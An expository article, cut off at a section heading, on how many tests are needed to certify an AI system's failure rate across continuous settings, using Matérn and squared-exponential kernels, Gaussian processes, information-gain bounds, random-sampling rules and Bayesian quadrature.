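# How many evaluations can certify a smooth safety score: information-gain bounds for Matérn and squared-exponential kernels

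## Failure rates over a configuration space and the Gaussian process model of them

An AI system's failure rate depends on the prompt, the sampling method, the tools attached to it and the amount of text it has to read. An evaluator can test only some of these settings, but whoever deploys the system wants to know about the others too. With kernel methods, a branch of statistics that deals with functions varying smoothly over a space, the evaluator can estimate failure rates at untested settings from results at tested ones, and work out beforehand how many tests this will take.

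The configuration space is the set of all configurations in which the system might run. Each configuration x is a point with d coordinates, one for the value of each setting. The failure rate f(x) is the probability that the system fails when it runs at x. A certificate is a statement about f that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, given stated assumptions. A typical one is that f stays below h, the highest acceptable failure rate. Regulators may come to want such statements. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) argues that a benchmark score cannot show that a system meets a regulatory obligation, because it describes a model under one protocol. deVadoss proposes that conformance should instead mean a failure rate over the contexts the deployed system encounters, with a declared confidence level and expiry date.

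### An assistant with two settings

An assistant that answers questions about documents might have two settings that vary continuously. The first is sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word; at zero it always picks the most likely one. The second is the fraction of the context window (the longest text the model can read at once) that the input fills. If each setting runs from 0 to 1, the configuration space is a unit square, with dimension d = 2. The point (0.5, 0.3) represents a temperature of 0.5 and a context window that is 30% full.

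To run a test, the evaluator picks a point x, draws a task at random from a fixed pool, runs the assistant once and records y = 1 for a failure or y = 0 for a pass. So f(x) averages over both the tasks in the pool and the randomness in the model's sampling. The model version and standing instructions are the same in every test.

Measurements on real models suggest that temperature and context length both affect failure rates, but not always in the same direction. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran 35 open-weight models at four temperatures and up to three context lengths. With 128K tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one), Llama 3.1 8B fell into endless repetition in 14.05% of its answers at temperature 0, and in 10.64%, 6.34% and 2.05% at temperatures 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. In *SafeChain* (2025), which examined models that reason at length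 before they answer, safety instead got worse as temperature rose. An evaluator therefore has to choose one kind of failure to define f, and cannot assume that the worst setting is in a known corner of the square.

The effect of context length is just as mixed. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the inputs of AI agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200K tokens of padding, while Grok 4 Fast's fell. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that the safety of Llama 3.1 models declines continuously as the context grows, while GPT-4o's drops sharply at the very start and changes little afterwards.

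### What tests leave open without smoothness

Roig also counted how often models invented an answer when asked about something that appears nowhere in the documents. GLM 4.6 did so for 7% of such questions at 32K tokens, 14% at 128K and 72% at 200K. An evaluator who stopped at 128K would have had no warning of the jump. Roig took no measurements at temperatures between 0.0 and 0.4, and notes that behaviour in that range may differ.

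Repeating tests at the same settings does not solve this problem. Suppose the evaluator tests each of n settings a thousand times, and every run passes. Let f₀ be the function that equals 0 everywhere, and let f₁ equal 0 at the n tested settings and 1 at all others. The results have exactly the same distribution under f₀ and f₁. Any procedure that issues a certificate with probability 0.95 when f₀ is true will therefore also issue it with probability 0.95 when f₁ is true, even though the assistant then fails almost everywhere. Adding new settings to the test plan does not help either, because any finite plan leaves infinitely many settings in the square untested.

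deVadoss gives a price for the gap. If an audit does not reach a region that carries a share q of the deployment, the worst-case regret (the loss from having to decide without knowing what happens there) is at least q/2, however precise the audit is elsewhere. That model has a finite list of contexts with unrelated failure probabilities, so a result in one context has no bearing on the next. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, make the same point about searching for the maximum of a function: on an infinite domain, one can approach it only if the function and the noise satisfy some regularity assumption.

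Smoothness is such an assumption, and it rules out f₁. If f cannot change quickly, a low failure rate at (0.5, 0.30) implies a fairly low one at (0.5, 0.31). How low depends on how quickly f can change, which the evaluator specifies by choosing a kernel.

### Kernels and what they allow

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the scores at two settings. The kernels used here equal 1 when the settings coincide and fall towards 0 as the settings move apart. A valid kernel must make the matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) positive semidefinite for any finite list of settings, which means that no weighted sum of the scores has negative variance.

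Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out the two standard families. Both depend only on the distance between the settings, measured in units of a length-scale ℓ, the distance over which scores stay strongly related. Write r = ‖x − x′‖/ℓ. The Matérn kernel with smoothness ν is

k(x, x′) = (2^(1−ν) / Γ(ν)) · (√(2ν) r)^ν · K_ν(√(2ν) r),

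where Γ is the gamma function and K_ν the modified Bessel function of the second kind. For the values of ν that people mostly use, the formula collapses into something simpler:

- ν = 1/2: exp(−r)
- ν = 3/2: (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r)
- ν = 5/2: (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) exp(−√5 r)

As ν grows without bound, the Matérn kernel turns into the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2). Putting distances into these formulas gives the following values.

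| Distance in length-scales | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.785 | 0.829 | 0.882 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.483 | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.011 |

At a distance of two length-scales, the kernels have nearly the same value. They differ at short distances, and this determines how smooth the functions are. With ν = 1/2, a plot of failure rate against context share would be unbroken but jagged at every magnification, with no definite slope anywhere. With ν = 3/2, the curve has a slope at every point and so no corners, but the slope itself varies jaggedly. With ν = 5/2, the slope also changes smoothly, and the curve looks smooth to the eye. The squared-exponential kernel gives functions that can be differentiated any number of times. The functions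 are continuous under all of these kernels, so none of them allows the failure rate to jump.

The calculations below use ν = 3/2 and ℓ = 0.2, so two settings a fifth of the context window apart have a correlation of 0.48. These values are illustrative, and choosing them for a real system is itself a problem.

### The Gaussian process and a worked example

A Gaussian process makes the kernel into a probability model over functions. It treats f as random, in such a way that the values of f at any finite list of settings follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with k(x, x′) as the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Before any test, the usual convention gives f a mean of zero everywhere. After n tests at x₁, …, xₙ with results y = (y₁, …, yₙ), f still follows a Gaussian process, now with posterior mean and posterior variance

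μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of tested settings, kₙ(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each tested setting, I is the identity matrix, and λ² is the assumed noise variance. The posterior mean is the predicted failure rate at x, and the posterior variance measures the remaining uncertainty about that rate.

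The model needs a noise term because a single run gives a poor estimate of f(x). *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, the verdict changed with the seed for 13% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, though the AI judge that assigned the verdicts caused some of these changes.

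The result of a pass/fail test can be written as y = f(x) + e, where the noise e equals 1 − f(x) with probability f(x) and −f(x) otherwise. Its mean is zero and its variance, f(x)(1 − f(x)), is at most 1/4. The noise is not Gaussian, but Vakili and colleagues require only that it be sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some constant R, the average of exp(te) is at most exp(t²R²/2) for every real number t. By Hoeffding's lemma, any zero-mean quantity that stays within an interval of length 1 meets this bound with R = 1/2. Independent pass/fail tests therefore satisfy the condition at every setting, even though the noise variance changes with f(x). Setting λ² = 1/4 matches the worst-case variance.

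Now take one test, at a = (0.5, 0.3). The variance formula reduces to σ₁²(x) = 1 − 0.8 k(x, a)². The variance was 1 everywhere beforehand. It falls to 0.20 at a itself, to 0.51 at settings 0.1 away and to 0.81 at settings 0.2 away. At a distance of 0.4 it is 0.98, so the test has taught the evaluator next to nothing there. (The steep drop at a reflects a loose starting point: a standard deviation of 1 is far more than a quantity between 0 and 1 needs.)

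However many times the evaluator runs the assistant at a, the variance at a setting 0.2 away cannot fall below 1 − 0.48², or about 0.77, because f can still change between the two settings even if f(a) is known exactly.

A test at a different point reduces the variance more. Adding one at b = (0.5, 0.7) lowers the variance at c = (0.5, 0.5), halfway between a and b, from 0.81 to 0.66. A third test, at c itself, lowers it to 0.18.

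After tests at a and b, the posterior mean at c depends on the results. It is 0.35 if the assistant passed at a and failed at b, 0.70 if it failed at both, and 0 if it passed at both. The posterior variance at c is 0.66 in all three cases, because y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. The variance depends only on where the evaluator tests.

This property lets an evaluator compute the uncertainty that will remain at every setting before running a single test. It also carries a risk, because contradictory results do not widen the uncertainty. If two nearly identical settings gave failure rates of 2% and 70% over many runs, σₙ² would be just as small as if the rates had agreed, and it would reflect the conflict only if the evaluator changed the kernel. The zero prior mean is also a risk, because the predicted failure rate returns to zero far from any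 test, and zero is the most optimistic prediction possible. A certificate must therefore rest on an upper limit, the posterior mean plus some multiple of σₙ(x), rather than on the posterior mean alone.

### The norm as a budget for height and roughness

A real failure rate f is a fixed, unknown function with values between 0 and 1, not a draw from a Gaussian process, whose values can fall outside that range. Vakili and colleagues therefore use the Gaussian process only to compute predictions and uncertainties. They assume that f itself belongs to the kernel's function space and that its norm there is at most B.

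That space is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains all weighted sums of kernel functions, f = Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ), where each k(·, xᵢ) is centred on a setting xᵢ. The squared norm of such a sum is ΣΣ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The space also contains the limits of convergent sequences of these sums.

The norm of f depends on both its height and its roughness. When k(x, x) = 1, |f(x)| can never exceed the norm, so a failure rate that reaches 0.3 anywhere needs a norm of at least 0.3. Kanagawa and colleagues explain how roughness enters for a Matérn kernel when ν + d/2 is a whole number. The squared norm then agrees, up to constant factors, with the sum of the integrated squares of f and all its derivatives up to order ν + d/2. Fourier analysis splits f into waves of different wavelengths, and the squared norm is a weighted total of their strengths, with more weight on shorter waves. In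 the running example, for waves much shorter than the length-scale, halving the wavelength at the same strength multiplies the contribution to the squared norm by about 2⁵ = 32. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the weight grows faster than any such power as the wavelength shrinks, so a finite norm is a much stronger assumption.

An evaluator's main worry is a spike in the failure rate between two clean tests, and a bound on the norm of f limits how high such a spike can be. Suppose noise-free readings show f = 0 at two settings. For f to reach 0.5 halfway between them, its norm must be at least 0.65 if the settings are 0.4 apart, 1.21 if they are 0.2 apart, and 2.79 if they are 0.1 apart. An evaluator who can justify assuming B = 1 can therefore rule out a 50% failure rate at the midpoint when the settings are 0.2 apart, but not when they are 0.4 apart. Real readings are noisy and the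 square has two dimensions, so actual certificates need far more tests, but the same reasoning applies.

It also explains why the posterior variance is still meaningful when f is fixed. Vakili and colleagues prove, without assuming that f is random, that σₙ²(x) is the sum of two terms. The first is the largest squared error that the prediction at x could have with noise-free readings, over all functions with norm at most 1. The second accounts for the noise. For functions with norm at most B, the largest noise-free error is B times as large.

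However, the probabilistic and norm assumptions are not interchangeable. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for both kernels here, a draw from the Gaussian process falls outside its kernel's RKHS with probability one, because draws are too rough to have a finite RKHS norm. Anyone issuing a certificate therefore has to state which assumption it uses.

### Information gain

The posterior variance describes one setting at a time. To compare whole test plans, the evaluator wants a single number for everything that n tests reveal about f. Information theory supplies one in mutual information, the amount by which learning the results reduces uncertainty about f. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, write it as H(y) − H(y | f), where H stands for entropy: the total unpredictability of the results, less the part that noise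 alone would cause. Under the Gaussian process model with Gaussian noise, this information gain has a closed form,

½ log det(I + K/λ²),

where det is the determinant. The idea goes back to Lindley's work on experimental design in 1956, according to Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, who leave out the ½, so that their values are twice as large.

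In the running example, one test yields 0.80 units of information (with natural logarithms). Two tests yield 1.10 at the same setting, 1.53 at settings 0.2 apart, and 1.61 at settings too distant to be related. Each new test adds ½ log(1 + σ²/λ²), where σ² is the posterior variance at the chosen setting just before the test, so a test where the model is already confident adds little. A hundred tests at one setting yield 3.0 in total, compared with 80 for a hundred tests at unrelated settings, if the square had room for that many.

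The maximum information gain γₙ is the most that any choice of n settings can achieve. It depends on the kernel, the configuration space, n and λ², but not on f or the results. Finding the best set of settings exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard). Srinivas and colleagues show that always testing next where the posterior variance is largest achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum, and they point out that this rule does not use the results along the way. How fast γₙ grows with n depends on the smoothness of the kernel, and Janz and colleagues have determined the rates for both families up to constant factors.

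Srinivas and colleagues introduced γₙ to study how to find the input with the highest reward from noisy trials. They measured success by regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best input in every trial. Their bound on the regret after n trials grows roughly as the square root of n times γₙ. An optimiser needs only one good point and can leave f uncertain over most of the space, but a certifier who wants a claim about every setting must reduce that uncertainty everywhere. Both need an interval around μₙ(x) that contains f(x) with known probability, and certification theory has adopted γₙ along with that interval. A recent example is *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a method for deciding whether a controller trained by reinforcement learning is fit for use in a safety-critical process. It models a deployability score, for which higher means safer, with a Gaussian process, assumes that the score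 lies in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel, and defines the safe region as the operating conditions where the score is at least h.

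## Deciding what to certify: an average, most settings, or every setting

A claim that the failure rate is below h can mean three different things, and they need very different numbers of tests:

- The average claim: the failure rate, averaged over the settings at which the system will actually run, is below h.
- The most-settings claim: no more than a stated share of settings, such as 5%, have a failure rate above h.
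- The every-setting claim: f(x) is below h at every point x in the configuration space.

An evaluator can establish the average and most-settings claims by random sampling, without assuming smoothness, and the number of tests needed does not depend on the dimension d. The every-setting claim needs a smoothness assumption, and so does mapping the region where the system fails. The examples below use h = 1% and 95% confidence.

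### The average over a known deployment

The deployment distribution describes how often the system runs at each setting. If p(x) is its density, the average failure rate is F = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx. To test the average claim, the evaluator draws a setting at random from this distribution, draws a task and runs the system once. The run fails with probability exactly F, whatever the shape of f and however many coordinates x has. If the evaluator draws a fresh setting and task each time, n tests behave like n tosses of a coin that lands on "fail" with probability F.

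If F is 1% or more, the probability that all n tests pass is at most 0.99^n. The evaluator wants this to be no more than 5%, so that a system over the limit rarely gets a certificate:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

A run of 299 tests without a failure is therefore enough. For other limits and confidence levels, the rule is n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − h), which at 95% confidence is close to 3/h. Medical statisticians published this result in 1983 as the rule of three, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The same rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate once the tests are done. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain-language descriptions into a modelling language for engineers, then corrected the errors a checker found. All 604 cases ended without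 errors, so the failure rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models.

The number of tests required rises from 2,995 for a limit of 0.1% to 29,956 for 0.01%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers on a test of that size 59% of the time. For a limit of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement at about three billion runs. It also describes how a formal proof can reduce that number. If the proof shows that a program can fail only on a share w of its inputs, the evaluator can sample from that share alone, which multiplies the required number of runs by w.

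The coin-toss argument fails if the tests are not independent. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation within families always makes a clean result weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent.

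Good systems can also fail certification. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes all 299 tests only 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% only 22% of the time, although both are under the 1% limit. *Available Guardrails* (2026) calls this probability the availability of a certificate, and shows that an evaluator who assumes a true failure rate can compute it exactly before testing. The evaluator can raise it by running more tests and tolerating some failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest failure rate consistent with the results at the chosen confidence level, determines how many failures are allowed. With 2,000 tests, the bound stays below 1% for up to 12 failures, and a system with a true rate of 0.5% meets that condition about 79% of the time. A system whose true rate is closer to the limit needs more tests to have a good chance of being certified.

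### Most settings

A low average is weak evidence about individual settings. An average failure rate below 1% implies only that fewer than 5% of settings have a failure rate above 20%. Showing that at most 5% of settings have a failure rate above 1% requires a stricter test.

One such test draws settings at random and runs the system 299 times at each. A bad setting, with a rate above 1%, passes all 299 runs with probability at most 0.05. If more than 5% of settings are bad, a randomly drawn setting passes with probability at most 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9525. The probability that m independently drawn settings all pass is then at most 0.9525^m, which drops below 0.05 at m = 62. The test takes 62 × 299 = 18,538 runs, regardless of the number of dimensions.

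Its weakness is that a single failure at any setting prevents certification. A system that fails once in 10,000 tests at every setting is a hundred times better than the limit, but its chance of passing all 18,538 tests is only 0.9999^18,538, or 16%, so the evaluator would reject it 84% of the time. Allowing one failure per setting reduces that chance of rejection to about 6.5%. The evaluator then needs 473 runs at each setting instead of 299, because a bad setting has a 5% chance of producing at most one failure in 473 runs. This raises the total to 29,326 tests.

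A plan that needs fewer tests runs one on each of 5,990 random settings. If all of them pass, the average failure rate is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. If more than 5% of settings had failure rates above 1%, the average would be above 0.05 × 1% = 0.05%, so the most-settings claim follows. The plan still has a 45% chance of rejecting the system that fails once in 10,000 tests. Testing each setting only once also can't reveal anything beyond the average.

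*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives an example of what repetition adds. If many coins are flipped twice each and the four possible outcomes turn up equally often, almost all the coins must be close to fair. If half the coins always landed heads and the other half always tails, single flips would still come up heads half the time, but the two flips of any one coin would always agree. Testing more settings does not make up for testing each one too few times. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) bounds the error in recovering the distribution of biases from N coins flipped t times each. When t is no larger than about log N, the error is of order 1/t, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

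The evaluator can also decide as results arrive whether to test the current setting again or move on to a new one. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) studies this choice for someone searching an infinite bag of coins for a single "heavy" one, which lands heads more often than the rest. If the search finds none, it is hard to tell whether heavy coins are very rare or differ very little from the others. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2019) uses adaptive flipping to estimate the fraction of coins whose bias is above a threshold, a problem closer to certification.

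Published safety results do not always make clear which kind of claim they support. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts for which it judged a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. The share of harmful responses is closer to what users experience, but readers cannot calculate it because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

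### Every setting

Both of the claims above can be true of a system with a serious fault. Suppose the document assistant fails half the time when the temperature is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the context window is 80% to 90% full, and never fails anywhere else. This region is 1% of the unit square, so if users spread evenly over the square, the average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%. The average claim easily holds, and so does the most-settings claim, since only 1% of settings are bad. But people who use those settings see half their answers fail, and a test of 62 randomly drawn settings has a 54% chance of missing the region entirely.

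Random sampling can find a region of this size, given a few hundred settings, but without smoothness a bad region can be as small as one likes. A norm bound sets a minimum size. If f has norm at most B and k(x, x) = 1, then for any two settings

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

For the illustrative kernel with ν = 3/2 and ℓ = 0.2, and with B = 1, a failure rate that reaches 50% at some point must exceed 1% everywhere within a distance of 0.069. Away from the edges, that region is a disc covering about 1.5% of the square, so a sufficiently dense set of tests will include a point inside it. With six settings instead of two, the corresponding ball fills only about one part in two million of the configuration space. The number of tests needed for the every-setting claim therefore depends on dimension, unlike for the other two claims, and no method can reduce it below a certain minimum.

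The number of tests needed also depends on the margin ε, the gap between h and the true worst failure rate. The evaluator has to estimate f near its peak accurately enough to tell the two apart, and with noisy tests, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests. The same difficulty arises in level-set estimation, which means finding all the points where an unknown function exceeds a threshold. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) compares this to surveying a channel with sonar to find where the water is deep enough for ships. In the paper's bounds on the number of tests, each point's contribution is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the function's value there and the threshold. Points exactly on the threshold would need infinitely many tests to classify, so the user can set a tolerance within which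 mistakes do not count.

An evaluator can find individual bad settings by random sampling. To find where the bad region ends, the evaluator must also infer failure rates between the tested points, which requires an assumption such as a kernel.

### Estimating an average from a kernel model

Since a kernel model predicts f everywhere, an evaluator could also use it for the average claim. This is Bayesian quadrature, which Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan popularised in the late 1980s. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, survey the field. The evaluator fits a Gaussian process to the test results and integrates the posterior mean over the deployment distribution. The estimate is a weighted sum of the results, Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights

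w = (K + λ²I)⁻¹ z, where zᵢ = ∫ k(x, xᵢ) p(x) dx.

Each zᵢ measures how much of the deployment lies close to test point xᵢ. A test near frequently used settings gets more weight, and two tests close together share their weight. The posterior variance of the average is ∬ k(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′ − zᵀw.

Without noise, these weights minimise the largest possible error over all functions with norm at most 1. As with predictions at a single setting, the posterior variance equals the square of this minimised worst-case error. For a fixed f with norm at most B, the estimate's error is therefore at most B times the posterior standard deviation. This bound is not guaranteed if f lies outside the kernel's function space.

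The potential gain over random sampling is large when readings are exact. In a one-dimensional example from Mahsereci and Karvonen, with the kernel min(x, x′) and a function f that starts at zero, Bayesian quadrature reduces to the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring readings with straight lines and adds up the area underneath. For n exact, evenly spaced readings, the posterior variance is 1/(12n²), so with 100 readings the error is at most 0.0029 times the norm of f, which for this kernel is the root-mean-square slope.

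If the 100 tests return only pass or fail, each result has noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. Each result gets a weight of about 1/100, so the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of up to 0.05, which is 17 times the error bound for exact readings of a function with norm 1. Increasing the number of tests to 10,000 reduces the interpolation error by a factor of 100 but reduces the noise by only a factor of 10.

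In *On Average-Case Error Bounds for Kernel-Based Bayesian Quadrature*, Cai, Lam and Scarlett (2022) collect the known error rates for functions with bounded norm and add several of their own. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, C is a positive constant, and the rates omit constant factors. The "Exact, fixed" column gives the largest error of the best deterministic method. The other two columns give expected errors for methods that may choose test points at random.

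| Kernel | Exact, fixed | Exact, random | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn | n^(−ν/d − 1/2) | n^(−ν/d − 1) | n^(−ν/d − 1) + σn^(−1/2) |
| Squared-exponential | at most exp(−C n^(1/d)) | at most exp(−(d/2) n^(1/d)) · n^(−1/2) | σn^(−1/2), for fixed σ |

The Matérn rates are minimax, meaning that some method achieves them and no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor. In the running example, with ν = 3/2 and d = 2, the error with exact readings shrinks as n^(−1.25) for fixed points and n^(−1.75) for random ones. With constant noise, it shrinks as n^(−0.5), the same rate as for plain random sampling.

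A short argument shows that noise sets this floor. Suppose the evaluator knows f except for a scale factor c. The average is then c times a known constant. Each test is in effect a noisy reading of c, and n such readings leave an error of order σ/√n. Real evaluators know less about f, so they cannot do better. Cai and colleagues prove this bound for Gaussian noise and any kernel that meets two mild conditions. It holds even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose each test.

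Pass/fail noise has the same effect. If the failure rate is the same at every setting, it is as smooth as a function can be, but estimating it still means estimating the bias of a coin, with a standard error of √(F(1 − F)/n). The factor F(1 − F) is small when failures are rare, which is why a run without failures gives a limit of 3/n rather than one proportional to 1/√n. Smoothness does not improve that limit either. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% everywhere passes 298 tests in a row with probability just over 5%, so no kernel method can certify the average claim from fewer than 299 clean tests unless its assumptions rule out such a system.

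A kernel model can still reduce the constant in front of 1/√n. When the evaluator samples settings from the deployment distribution, the variance of a single result comes from the noise at each setting and from the variation in f across settings. A good model of f can remove only the second part. For the assistant that fails half the time in 1% of the square, the two parts are almost equal, so a perfect model would halve the number of tests needed for a given error. For a system with a failure rate of 0.5% everywhere, it would save no tests. An evaluator who knew where the bad region was could save far more tests by testing mainly there, but finding that region is the harder problem.

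Cai and colleagues propose a method that benefits from a good model but does not depend on one. The evaluator uses half the tests to fit a model of f, then integrates the model. The evaluator runs the other half at settings drawn at random from the deployment distribution and corrects the integral by the average gap between these results and the model's predictions. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the kernel is wrong, because the second half of the tests measures the model's error directly. In the paper's simulations, plain random sampling did well when the noise was high and poorly when it was low. On functions generated from the kernel, the combined method generally had the strengths of both random sampling and the kernel model, although the kernel model alone was sometimes better.

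Much of the other theory assumes exact readings. Briol, Oates and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Integration*, proved the first rates at which the posterior of such a method converges to the true integral. Bandoni, Robert and Stoehr (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Randomised Kernel Quadrature*, work out where to place random test points, and recommend flattening the deployment distribution so that little-used regions get more tests than their share of use. *BayesSum* (2025) extends Bayesian quadrature to discrete spaces. Mahsereci and Karvonen report that the noisy case has had little attention beyond the work of Cai and colleagues. They also find that, apart from some special cases, the method cannot seriously compete with random sampling in high dimensions or when a problem needs many evaluations, partly because its computing time grows as the cube of n. Even so, Huang, Zeng and colleagues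 (2026), in *ProEval*, apply it to generative AI models, alongside a separate search for the region of failures.

An average is much easier to certify than a maximum because a narrow spike hardly affects it. If the failure rate spikes to 50% in a region a tenth of the range wide in each of two dimensions, the spike adds at most 0.5 percentage points to a uniform average. In six dimensions it adds less than one part in a million, although the worst failure rate is still 50%.

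### When the deployment changes

An average certificate applies to the distribution from which the evaluator drew the tests. If users of the flawed assistant move towards long documents, so that the bad region accounts for 40% of use instead of 1%, the average failure rate rises from 0.5% to 20% even though the system has not changed. Kaur points out that, in general, a clean result on one distribution does not limit the failure rate on another unless some assumption links the two. Tests can differ greatly from actual use. Kaur measured similarity by the words in the prompts and found an average of 0.18 between prompts within safety benchmarks, but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and 9,089 real user queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

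Assuming a limit on the size of the shift is one way to preserve part of the certificate. If no setting becomes more than three times as common as before, an average below 1% stays below 3%. The most-settings claim weakens in the same way if the evaluator drew settings from the deployment distribution, since a bad share of at most 5% can grow to at most 15%. If the evaluator drew settings evenly from the configuration space, the claim is about the space itself and does not change with use, but it also does not rule out every user being in the bad 5%.

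With a kernel model, the evaluator can also reuse the old tests when the deployment changes. The posterior for f does not depend on p(x), so Bayesian quadrature can compute the new average by substituting the new density into the formulas. The uncertainty grows if the new deployment puts more weight on settings with few tests nearby, and the estimate is only as reliable as the kernel.

The every-setting claim still holds if people change how often they use each setting, as long as they stay inside the configuration space. If f itself changes, all three claims need new tests, because harder tasks or an updated model can raise the failure rate everywhere.

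## How much information evaluations can give under each kernel

The maximum information gain γₙ rises with every test, but more and more slowly, because tests in a bounded configuration space eventually crowd together. If γₙ stays far below n, most tests in a long plan must land where the model's uncertainty about f is already fairly low, which makes it possible to certify infinitely many settings from finitely many tests. For a fixed noise variance, Janz and colleagues established the following rates in August 2026, up to constant factors that do not depend on n.

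| Kernel | Effective dimension | Maximum information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn | n^(d/(2ν+d)) | n^(d/(2ν+d)) |
| Squared-exponential | (log n)^d / (log log n)^d | (log n)^(d+1) / (log log n)^d |

### Slow and fast components

A kernel splits f into components, from slow trends that span the whole configuration space to fast ripples. Mercer's theorem gives the split as

k(x, x′) = Σ wₘ φₘ(x) φₘ(x′),

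where each φₘ is a fixed pattern with a mean square of 1 and the weights wₘ are positive and decreasing. Under the Gaussian process model, f is a sum of these patterns with independent random coefficients, and wₘ is the variance of the coefficient of φₘ. When k(x, x) = 1, the weights add up to 1. Spectral decay is the speed at which they fall.

The patterns for the document assistant's unit square have no simple formula, but they become ordinary waves if one treats opposite edges as joined, so that each wave completes a whole number of cycles along each side. The numbers below for the running example use this simplification, which makes the totals somewhat too low. With ℓ = 0.2, the flat component has a weight of 0.25 under all four kernels. A wave with ten cycles across the square has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for ν = 1/2, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for ν = 3/2, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for ν = 5/2, and 1.3 × 10⁻³⁵ under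 the squared-exponential kernel.

For a Matérn kernel, the weight of a fast wave is proportional to its frequency raised to the power −(2ν + d). In the running example (ν = 3/2, d = 2), doubling the frequency therefore divides the weight by 32. The same factor appeared in the RKHS norm because the squared norm divides each squared coefficient by the corresponding wave's weight.

Now suppose the evaluator spreads n tests evenly over the square. Together they measure each coefficient with a noise variance of about λ²/n. The model gave the coefficient a variance of wₘ beforehand, and the tests remove a fraction

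wₘ / (wₘ + λ²/n)

of it. This is close to 1 when wₘ is well above λ²/n and close to 0 when it is well below. So n tests resolve the components whose weight exceeds roughly λ²/n and leave the rest almost untouched.

With λ² = 1/4, the ten-cycle wave crosses this threshold after about 2,000 tests for ν = 1/2, 21,000 for ν = 3/2 and 196,000 for ν = 5/2. Under the squared-exponential kernel it would take about 2 × 10³⁴. A smoother kernel leaves fewer components to measure because it assumes that ripples are nearly absent, not because tests reveal more about them. If the assistant's failure rate rose and fell ten times across the square, a squared-exponential model would keep treating the pattern as noise.

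The next table counts the components above the threshold in the running example, with the larger counts rounded.

| Tests | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 37 | 25 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 920 | 233 | 129 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 510 | 57 |

The Matérn rate comes from the same count. In d dimensions, about M^d waves have frequencies up to M. The weight at frequency M is about M^(−(2ν+d)), which stays above λ²/n until M reaches about (n/λ²)^(1/(2ν+d)). The number of resolved waves is then about (n/λ²)^(d/(2ν+d)). For ν = 3/2 and d = 2, the exponent is 2/5, so a hundred times as many tests should resolve about 6.3 times as many components. The counts in the table (37, 233 and 1,500) grow at about this rate.

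### Effective dimension

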